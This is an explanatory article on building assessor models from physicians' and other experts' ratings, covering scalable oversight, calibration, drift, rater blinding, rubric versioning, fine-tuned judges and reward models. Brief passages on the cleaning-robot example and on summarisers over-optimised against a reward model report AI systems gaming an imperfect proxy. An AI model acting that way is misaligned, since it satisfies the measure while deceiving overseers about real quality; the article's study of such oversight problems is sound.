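# Training Assessor Models on Expert Judgements: Calibration, Re-verification and the Limits of Expert Supply

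## What a trained assessor is and why experts are scarce

An assessor is a model that developers train on human experts' ratings and then use in place of the experts to judge the work of other AI systems. Researchers also call it a judge, grader, autograder or evaluator. Assessors are useful mainly because there is often more work to judge than experts have time for. If a clinic's AI answers 10,000 patient questions a week and a physician needs six minutes to rate each answer, rating them all would take 1,000 hours a week, the full working time of 25 physicians.

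That clinic is fictional, but *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a close counterpart at the Mayo Clinic, where a virtual assistant answers questions from surgical patients. Two physicians rated each of 1,285 exchanges and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then tested how well a language model could reproduce the physicians' ratings.

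### Who rates what

In the fictional clinic, the AI that answers patients is the system under assessment, the one whose outputs the assessor judges. The physicians are the expert panel, the qualified people whose ratings train or check the assessor.

The panel rates a sample of answers, which takes 60 hours if two physicians each rate the same 300. Developers build the assessor from some of those ratings and test it on others. The assessor then scores all 10,000 answers every week, and the clinic uses the scores to report on its AI, to withhold answers, or to train the AI further. The physicians' judgement therefore reaches the system indirectly, through the assessor. From time to time, the panel has to rate new answers to check whether the scores still match what physicians think.

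An assessor can take three forms. The simplest is a general language model prompted with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, often with points. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives the original question, the answer under review, and either the rubric or a reference answer.

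A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on expert ratings, so that the standard is stored in its weights and doesn't have to fit in a prompt. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), this training raised a small open model's agreement with physicians from 0.332 to 0.560, where 1 is perfect agreement. But OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.818 with only a prompt and five worked examples.

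A reward model returns a number that developers use to train another model. They usually fit the reward model to comparisons, in which people pick the better of two outputs, because many people find this easier than scoring a single output.

### Where the idea came from

Early work on the subject trained reward models on human comparisons, starting with robots and video games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the difficulty of supervising such systems, which it called "scalable oversight", using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt, so the trainer relies on quick signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by pushing the mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining a small number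 of careful judgements with frequent use of an imperfect proxy, possibly a learned one, which is the basic idea of an assessor.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built such a proxy and made it work on hard tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. The reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward while people continued to make new comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The contractors were not experts. They worked from a task description of a sentence or two, which is enough for judging a backflip.

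Language tasks needed far more human time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used thousands of labeller hours to collect 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a summariser on its scores. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

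In the same paper, the team trained summarisers increasingly hard against an early version of the reward model. Labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The models in both studies are tiny by present standards, but anyone who trains a system on an assessor's scores still has to account for this effect.

### What an error costs

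Whether an assessor is good enough depends on what its owner does with the scores. In the Mayo Clinic figures, physicians judged 928 of the 1,285 responses correct (72.2%), while the automated judge marked 913 correct (71.1%). That gap of about one point hardly matters to someone who only wants to measure quality, such as whether the assistant is right about 70% or 90% of the time.

The gap is small because the judge's 85 disagreements with physicians partly cancel out. The judge rejected 50 responses that physicians had accepted, and it accepted 35 of the 357 that physicians had rejected. Suppose the fictional clinic used an assessor with the same error rates to pass or block individual answers. Each week it would pass about 270 answers that a physician would reject and block about 390 that a physician would accept. These errors would not cancel out, because each concerns a particular patient.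 Many of the 270 would be harmless, because the physicians also counted incomplete answers and needless advice to call an ambulance as incorrect, but the clinic could not tell which ones. Collaco and colleagues ran their judge after the fact, with no effect on anyone's care, and they recommend it only as an aid to physicians, who would still judge the uncertain and safety-sensitive cases.

Scoring errors do the most harm when the scores are used as a training signal, because the system being assessed then changes in response to them. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A mild bias towards length shifts the average in a quality report only slightly, but in training it rewards padding across thousands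 of examples.

Length is one of several known biases. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists preferences for outputs from models of the same family and for certain styles and keywords, and concludes that researchers have to test an autograder on the specific task it will grade. Same-family preference may have affected the Mayo Clinic result, since the assistant and its judge ran on the same Google model.

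### Three shortages

Expert judgement is scarce, slow and expensive, which limits how much AI output people can check. This limit is called the expert bottleneck. Scalable oversight is the wider field that tries to get around it by developing methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided.

AI work can be too plentiful for experts to review or too difficult for them to judge. These are separate problems, but the literature has used "scalable oversight" for both, moving from the first towards the second. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions. In 2016 the term meant making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues redefined it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, it meant supervising systems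 that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, keeps both definitions, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) combines them in a sentence about agents that work too fast for a reviewer or outside the reviewer's expertise. Neither definition covers a third problem, that experts disagree. It helps to keep the three problems apart because an assessor that copies expert judgement relieves only the first.

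Expert hours are scarce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, asked experienced practitioners to compare pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The published results rest on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours, about one person's working year. Expert time can also be expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labelling.

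Against this, copying works very well. The physicians who rated clinical summaries with the instrument that Croxford and colleagues adopted needed ten minutes for each one. The automated judge needed 22 seconds and about five cents. At that price the fictional clinic could score its 10,000 weekly answers for $500, or one hour of the oncologist. (The price leaves out the panel's time in building and checking the assessor.)

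Disagreement among annotators would remain even with unlimited access to them, as *Metric Match* points out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of 22.5% over 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. *Thomson* (2026) explains that inconsistent experts spoil both the reference labels and any test of the assessor against them, however well the assessor was designed. Developers therefore measure the expert agreement baseline, which is how much experts agree with one another on the same items, and compare the assessor's agreement with experts to it. In *GDPval*, the trained grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider their grader "a full substitute" for experts.

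How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the automated rater 96.2%. Its rubrics cover checkable facts, such as whether a computed value lies within a tolerance or a required field is present. The *GDPval* experts had to judge which of two whole pieces of work was better, considering structure, style and relevance. A developer can therefore raise agreement by splitting the question into smaller factual ones, and often should, but this risks removing the part that needed an expert. Training an assessor on divided ratings doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the assessor will reproduce an average of the two camps or the view of the larger one, and neither result establishes who was right.

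The last shortage is of competence, since for some work no available expert can judge the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes human mistakes as a tractable problem when they come from a lack of time or attention, and as a fundamental one when people misjudge hard examples despite having all the information and plenty of time. A mild version of the fundamental problem already exists in medicine. Bowman and colleagues observe that a language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or debunked, so a clinician who reads its advice may not be able to tell which kind it draws on.

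Copying expert ratings doesn't help here and may do harm. If the physicians on the panel miss a certain kind of error, an assessor trained on their ratings will probably miss it too, 10,000 times a week, and give a reassuring score each time. Other methods address this problem directly. For tasks beyond any single expert, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses weaker labels, which rule out a wrong answer without naming the right one. Researchers have also run experiments in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

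### Re-verification, recalibration and retraining

Even the saving in hours is not permanent, because the scores of an assessor built in January may not mean the same in June. The clinic may have updated its AI, which now writes a different kind of answer. The provider of the assessor's underlying model may have changed it. Or a new guideline may have come out, and physicians now reject advice they used to accept. Loss of agreement between the assessor and experts, whatever the cause, is called drift. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which describes the choice of a judge for a dental hygiene coach, expects a chosen model or judge to go out of date within months, so it offers a repeatable procedure instead of recommending a particular judge.

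Re-verification means checking the assessor against fresh expert ratings, without changing the assessor. Suppose the clinic's physicians rate a new batch of answers on a five-point scale and find that the assessor scores them half a point too high, evenly across the scale. The assessor is no longer calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a certain score no longer receive that rating from experts on average. Recalibration corrects this by adjusting the score scale or the prompt. Here, subtracting half a point from every score is enough.

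Suppose instead that the assessor gives its highest scores to answers that follow a withdrawn guideline. Subtracting half a point from every score leaves those answers at the top. The clinic can try a new instruction in the prompt, which still counts as recalibration. If that fails, the clinic has to retrain the assessor on new ratings or stop using it. Retraining requires the most expert work, because it takes one set of expert ratings to train the assessor and another to test the result.

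Clinics can save some physician time between checks by having the assessor regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with stored expert ratings. If the scores change, something in the assessor has changed. The anchor set can't show whether the physicians have changed their minds, so the clinic still has to ask them.

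## Collecting the expert judgements

Physicians have to rate the fictional clinic's 300 answers before the clinic can build or test an assessor. The clinic must choose the physicians, decide exactly what they will judge, and plan for answers they disagree on.

### Who rates

For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to rate answers to patients' questions at $25 an hour. They chose candidates by credentials and recent jobs, then ran two pilot rounds in which physicians had to explain their reasons when they disagreed widely with the others. The pilots are worth copying because a CV doesn't show how someone will apply a set of instructions. All six physicians had between 3 and 15 years of experience treating patients, but their specialties included radiology and pathology, while the questions concerned primary care. Bologna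 and colleagues acknowledge that some credentials may have been out of date, overstated or false.

Which qualified physician judges an answer seems to matter little. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas studied why the 186 physicians who graded AI answers for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Each physician judged whether an answer met a given criterion, yes or no. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing seven outlying graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, but the researchers had to infer specialties from the questions each physician received and could have missed an effect.

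The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variation, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained, and it includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences in quality, where both physicians pass one answer and both fail another. When two people give yes-or-no ratings, the variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree. Here that variance was about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement about the same answer makes up roughly 60% of all the variation. Hardly any of that disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others.

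### Which answers to rate

A random sample of the answers patients receive is the safest start, because those are the answers the assessor will have to judge. The sample should also cover many different questions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports on a 2024 contest for systems that answer questions with citations. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and the organisers couldn't afford to have judges read them all. Judges checked only the first citation for each sentence, which left enough money to cover more topics. For the clinic, the same reasoning favours one answer to each of 300 questions over ten answers to each of 30.

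A random sample may contain few borderline answers, and physicians disagree most about those. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 1.9% of cases where nearly all judgements of an answer were favourable, and in 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since an answer that everyone passes can't be in dispute, but a weaker effect remained after they corrected for that. The clinic may therefore want extra borderline answers, stored separately so that they don't distort its averages. A first round of ratings is the most dependable way to find them, because they are hard to identify in advance. Length, wording and similar features predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

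The clinic can do more about missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians tagged some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians later disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. True medical ambiguity, where medicine has no settled answer, had no such effect (13.4%).

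This is probably because physicians can agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, for instance by admitting that the evidence is divided. But if a message doesn't mention whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may assume she is and another that she isn't. Raters should therefore see everything the AI saw, including earlier messages and any patient records. If the patient left out a fact, the clinic shouldn't add it, because real patients will keep leaving such facts out. Instead, the clinic can specify in the instructions how raters should treat the gap, for example by requiring a good answer to ask about pregnancy. This won't remove most of the disagreement, since the uncertainty tags explained only about 3% of its variation.

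### Whole answers or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they judge an answer sentence by sentence. They took 100 real patient questions, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer both as a whole and by judging six of its sentences one at a time. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and alternated the two methods. The table shows agreement among the physicians, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sentence method has two figures, one for agreement on single sentences and one for agreement on a yes-or-no verdict that the researchers derived from them.

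| What physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can often check a medical claim by reading only the sentence that contains it, but relevance depends on the whole answer. No single sentence shows that a warning is missing, which may be why neither method gave good agreement on risks. The high agreement figures for correctness need some caution because nearly all the sentences were correct. Physicians who almost always chose "correct" would almost always agree, and the agreement statistic doesn't adjust for this.

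The method also changed which answers scored highest. When physicians judged whole answers, those written by other physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they judged individual sentences, the physician-written answers scored 0.99, slightly above both models. The physician-written answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for information. If they are right, an assessor trained on whole-answer ratings would learn the experts' bias toward long answers.

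Rating each sentence took 460 seconds per answer, and rating the whole answer took 239. For the clinic's 600 ratings (two physicians, 300 answers), that is 77 hours instead of 40. Rating three sentences instead of six removed most of the extra time, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with the full version. Sampling sentences works for measuring average quality but is risky for deciding whether to send a particular answer. If one sentence in an answer of eight is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

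The clinic could sensibly have physicians judge correctness for each sentence and relevance for the answer as a whole. It also has to choose a scale. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, that yes-or-no criteria produce more agreement than finer scales. Some of that gain comes from discarding information, since two physicians who would have given a 3 and a 5 may both answer yes. Nagl also advises keeping "not applicable" and "uncertain" separate from "not met". If they share one label, the assessor can't learn the difference.

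### Scores or comparisons

Physicians could pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Comparison works well for ranking answers. In one legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, attorneys recovered the order of three quality levels almost perfectly by comparing pairs, but barely at all by scoring against a rubric.

But a comparison alone doesn't show whether either answer is fit to send to a patient, because the better of two dangerous answers still wins. It also gives no reasons unless the physician writes them down, and its result depends on which other answers were in the batch. If the clinic wants to withhold bad answers, it needs scores or yes-or-no criteria with a fixed meaning. If it only wants to train its AI to prefer one answer over another, comparisons suit it better. It can also combine the two by scoring every answer and then comparing those with equal scores.

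### How many raters per answer

With a single rating, the clinic can't tell whether an unusual score reflects the answer or the rater's opinion. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) shows how much additional raters help. Klein and Hart collected 80 answers to the same contract law question from 16 law schools and had professors grade all of them on a five-point scale. Nagl puts the number of professors at 17 and notes that they had no scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of .58, while the average across all the professors had a reliability of .96.

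The Spearman-Brown formula connects these two numbers. Suppose that a share *r* of the variance in one grader's grades reflects what all the graders see in the answers, and the rest, 1 − *r*, is individual error. If the errors are independent, averaging over *k* graders divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the common part unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* divided by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, which simplifies to

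$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = .58, the combined reliability of three graders is 1.74/2.16, or about .81. It is .73 for two graders, .87 for five and .96 for 17. Going from one grader to three raises reliability by .23, while going from five to 17 adds only .09.

Averaging removes errors that differ from grader to grader, but not errors that all graders make. In Klein and Hart's study, the professors' average grade correlated .56 with answer length and .25 with handwriting quality. Some of the credit for length may have been deserved, because a longer answer can cover more legal issues. Credit for handwriting is harder to justify, although students with neat handwriting may also have known more law. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) found that high grades went to answers that dealt with the major issues and argued both sides,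 which is what a law exam should reward, but also to answers with more legal jargon.

Suppose all 17 professors add half a point for neat handwriting. Their average then includes it, and the formula counts it towards their reliability. A reliability of .96 means that another panel of similar professors would produce nearly the same average, but that average could still be wrong.

In the same study, Klein and Hart predicted the professors' average grade from the length of an answer and the student's score on the law school admission test, with a correlation of .68. Grades from two laymen had a correlation of .63 with the professors' average. An assessor model can therefore agree fairly well with an expert panel without assessing any law. To check whether its physicians share an error, the clinic could show them two versions of an answer that differ only in length, or add raters who trained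 elsewhere.

With a fixed budget of 600 ratings, the clinic can cover 600 answers once, 300 twice or 200 three times. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that favours rating more items once the budget is large enough, but the result holds only under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favours more ratings per item when the aim is to compare whole distributions of opinion on subjects such as toxic language. The clinic wants to know both how good its answers are and how often physicians differ, so two ratings per answer is a reasonable compromise.

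Another option is to have a second physician rate only a sample. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, requires two ratings for every response to one type of question, but for only 15% or 25% of the responses to two other types. That still comes to 14,400 judgements, or about 576 hours. The plan sets the rating budget before the questions are final and reduces the samples to fit it.

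### Keeping or settling disagreements

When two raters disagree, there is no majority. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. If the clinic's physicians disagreed at the HealthBench rate, they would split on about 68 of the 300 answers. A third physician could break those ties in seven hours, but wouldn't check the other 232 answers, on some of which the first two physicians may have agreed by chance or made the same mistake.

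Two experts who disagree can also talk it over, as the Mayo Clinic physicians did. Discussion works well when one of them has misread the answer or overlooked a fact. But if they hold different medical opinions, the agreed rating may only reflect who was more senior or more stubborn.

Either way, the clinic should keep the original ratings next to the settled one and note the reason for any change. The clinic needs a single rating to decide whether to withhold an answer, but developers testing the assessor also need the original ratings to distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with the minority, as Borgohain and Mariathas point out. Nagl cites an experiment on questions with several defensible ratings. When researchers forced raters to give one label and chose automated judges by how well they matched it, those judges performed up to 31% worse.

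Some disagreement reflects inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion, because the same physician might rate the same answer differently next week. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this because no HealthBench physician rated the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who had diagnosed atypia, a borderline finding, repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time when they saw the same sample again. The clinic can check for inconsistency by giving physicians some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without telling them. It should repeat more than the six that Bologna and colleagues used, which were too few for a firm result.

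### Why raters work blind

Physicians should rate an answer before they see the assessor's score. Suppose a physician and the assessor agree on 80% of answers when they judge independently. If the physician sees the score first and defers to it in half of the remaining cases, measured agreement rises to 90% even though the assessor has not improved.

Annotators who see a model's suggested labels tend to move towards them. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelling transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers on subjective tasks. The suggestions made the crowdworkers more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers then graded the model against those labels,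 its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as .56 on some tasks.

Suggestions can improve the labels themselves. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions agreed with one another more and were more accurate. They also rejected roughly three suggestions in ten and didn't become more compliant over time. This is a good reason to show suggestions when the only aim is a large set of decent labels. But the clinic needs its ratings to test the assessor, so the assessor's suggestions can't be allowed to influence them.

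Physicians shouldn't see each other's ratings either. According to Nagl, people who grade second tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. This would make the experts look more consistent than they are. The rating software can enforce all this by locking each physician's rating before it reveals any other. If the physician then changes their mind, the software should save the new rating as a separate entry.

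### When the criteria change during rating

Raters often work out what they want from an answer only once they have read some. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and automated checks for a model's outputs. The user grades some outputs, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades. Users needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their idea of what the criteria should be, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The researchers called this criteria drift, which is separate from the drift of an assessor. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how common the problem is, but *RubricCraft* (2026), a work on writing criteria, still treats the study as the closest precedent.

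In the clinic, the two physicians might start with a rubric about accuracy and tone. After 120 answers, they notice that the AI keeps sending people with minor complaints to the emergency department, and they begin to mark down answers that do this. They scored the first 120 without that penalty, so an assessor trained on all 300 would learn from a mixture of two standards. Averaging the physicians' scores would not reveal the problem, because both changed their standard at the same time.

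The remedy is to number the versions of the rubric, as with software. For exams, Nagl recommends fixing the rubric before grading begins. If a defect appears later, the examiner issues a new version, documents the change and regrades the earlier scripts on the criteria that changed. In the clinic, the two physicians would rate the 120 answers again on the new criterion only, which would take them two hours each at a minute per answer. Every rating in the table should carry the number of the rubric version used. *Qistas* adds the useful habit of recording each ruling on a doubtful case as a numbered rule that also applies to later cases.

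Most changes are easier to make in a pilot. The physicians could rate 30 answers, argue about them and revise the rubric before starting on the 300. The pilot answers should stay out of the main set, because the physicians will have revised the rubric with those answers in mind. The revised rubric still won't cover every fault, so the rating form should include a box for other problems.

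## Training the assessor

The clinic now has 300 answers, each rated by two physicians. It can use them to revise a prompt, train a small network that corrects a language model's answers, fine-tune a model that writes verdicts, or train a reward model on comparisons. Before it starts, it should set some aside for testing, because an assessor nearly always scores better on the answers used to develop it than on new ones.

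### Revising a rubric prompt

The cheapest method changes only the prompt. A developer prompts a language model with the physicians' rubric and has it rate 100 of the clinic's answers, then reads the ones where the model and the physicians disagree and looks for a pattern. Suppose the model accepted nine answers that both physicians had rejected, and six of those told patients to stop taking a blood thinner without asking their surgeon. The rubric requires only that advice be safe. The developer adds an instruction to reject any advice to stop a prescribed drug without consulting the clinic, then reruns the 100 answers to see whether it fixed the six errors without causing others. The final check has to use different answers, because the developer wrote the instruction to fix errors in these ones.

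*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of prompting a model to grade open-ended work. It used four collections that humans had already graded: school essays, answers about specialised biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The study measured normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the human score as a fraction of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with a weaker grader for comparison.

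| Grader | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, original rubric | 0.286 | – | 0.129 | 0.346 |
| GPT-4.1, original rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4.1, rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4.1, rubric split into separate criteria | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt tuned by software | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

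In the study's headline result, the simplest method, a single prompt containing the original rubric, cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Those figures come from the last two columns, where the weaker graders had the same rubric. One was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, and the other was Prometheus 1, a judge fine-tuned from a Llama 2-generation model. The gain therefore shows the value of a better model but provides little evidence about prompts.

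The GPT-4.1 rows compare prompts, and the elaborate methods mostly did either no better or much worse. The tuning software searched for the prompt wording that worked best on artificial answers written by one model and scored by another. Dev and colleagues suspect that the resulting prompts fitted those answers too closely. But judging one rubric criterion at a time did help some smaller models, and it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

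None of the five methods revised the rubric against real expert ratings, so the clinic can't use the study to predict how much it will gain from its own revisions. But the study is good reason for the clinic to start from the physicians' rubric as written, and to keep a change only if it improves agreement with the physicians on fresh answers.

The clinic should try this route first. It needs only enough ratings to expose the common errors and test the result. Physicians can read and correct everything the developer has added, and including a new guideline takes minutes. The route stops yielding improvements when no one can explain what causes the remaining errors.

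### Correcting a fixed model with a small network

Some scoring errors follow a pattern even though no instruction corrects them. A model might give nearly every answer a 4 but be slightly less sure of the 4 when the answer is bad. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) uses such differences in confidence. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to translate the model's scores, and its confidence in them, into the ratings that particular people would give.

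The study evaluated a chat assistant for users of Microsoft's cloud service. Five versions of the assistant held 250 conversations with simulated users, and three annotators from a pool of 24 professionals rated each one, which produced 741 usable questionnaires. Eight of the nine questions covered specific qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and whether the citations supported the claims. The ninth asked how satisfied the annotator would have been as the user, on a scale of 1 to 4.

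GPT-3.5, a weak model by present standards, answered the same nine questions about each conversation. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, which makes about 35 numbers per conversation. This list, **x**, goes into a network with two small hidden layers, the first of which computes

$$\mathbf{z}_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^{a})\,[1;\mathbf{x}]\big)$$

Here *W*₁ contains weights that all annotators share, and *W*₁ᵃ contains adjustments for annotator *a*. The 1 supplies a constant term, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The later layers also combine shared and personal weights, and the network outputs a probability for each rating that annotator *a* might give. If those probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for ratings 1 to 4, the predicted rating is their weighted average, 2.8. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the annotators'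 actual ratings, first on all nine questions and then on overall satisfaction alone.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the network on synthetic conversations outside its training data and on 223 real conversations between 13 of the annotators and the assistant. They reported the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error. On the real conversations, GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings had an error of 0.901, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. Correcting those ratings without the other eight questions reduced the error to 0.784. With all nine questions, it was 0.422, or 0.601 without the personal weights. On the synthetic conversations, the error with all nine questions was 0.396.

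The lowest of these errors are hard to believe. The network's predictions correlated only 0.35 with the real ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.8. With that correlation, the error could be no smaller than 0.8 × √(1 − 0.35²), or about 0.75. The low errors and the correlation could both be right if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each annotator, but their description suggests a single correlation over all ratings. By both measures, the extra questions and the personal weights helped, and that conclusion is safer than any estimate of how much.

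This route suits a clinic with several hundred ratings, physicians who use the scale differently, and a model that it can't or doesn't want to retrain. The physicians must answer the detailed questions as well as the overall one, and the model's provider must reveal the answer probabilities. The clinic must also decide whose rating to predict. It could average the predictions for all its physicians, or withhold an answer whenever the network predicts that any of them would reject it. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a similar rule for lawyers searching documents, who may want to review everything that at least one trusted colleague would call relevant.

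### Fine-tuning a judge on verdicts and explanations

Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights. The training examples must therefore contain the text that the judge should produce, usually an explanation followed by a verdict. Experts rarely write the explanations. In the common recipe, which Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a stronger "teacher" model supplies them:

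1. The developer collects questions with two answers each, one of them known to be better.
2. The teacher, here GPT-4o, reads each pair several times. Each time, it writes an explanation and picks an answer.
3. The developer sorts these outputs into correct ones, where the pick matches the known verdict, and incorrect ones.
4. The developer keeps only the pairs for which the teacher produced at least one output of each kind.

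Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce the correct outputs word by word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the incorrect outputs. For each pair of correct and incorrect outputs, it makes the correct one more probable relative to the incorrect one than it was before training.

Singh and colleagues trained three models on about 70,000 examples from mathematics problems, taking the verdicts from the answer key. They counted a judgement as right only if the model picked the better solution when the two were shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. On new problems, the largest model scored 40.8% before training, 47.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 68.6% after DPO and 71.4% after a combination of the two. The combination was also best for the two smaller models, although one of them did worse with DPO alone than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

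Matching an answer key shows that the teacher's verdict is correct, but not that its explanation is, and matching the clinic's physicians would have the same limit. Suppose a physician prefers one answer because the other misses a drug interaction, and the teacher picks the same answer because it is better organised. The verdicts match, so the teacher's explanation enters the training data as a correct example, and the judge learns to look at organisation. A teacher that guesses between two answers will match the physician half the time. The clinic could reduce the problem by asking physicians for a one-line reason and discarding explanations that don't mention that reason.

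The clinic's 300 answers are probably too few to fine-tune a judge. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that has thousands of verdicts and wants a small, cheap judge on its own computers, perhaps because patient data can't leave the building. The organisation also has to maintain the judge, since fine-tuned judges become less accurate as the systems they assess change.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

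Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a score, *r*, and no explanation. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where an expert has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that the expert prefers answer A to answer B:

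$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{other})$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a physician prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.8)), or 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if she chooses A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if she chooses B. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the loss gradient for each score equals the probability the model gave to the answer she rejected, which is 0.31 if she chose A and 0.69 if she chose B.

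DPO also uses this loss but has no separate scoring layer. It scores a piece of text by dividing the text's current probability by its probability when training began, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Before the clinic could use the scores to block bad answers, it would have to work out which physician ratings they correspond to.

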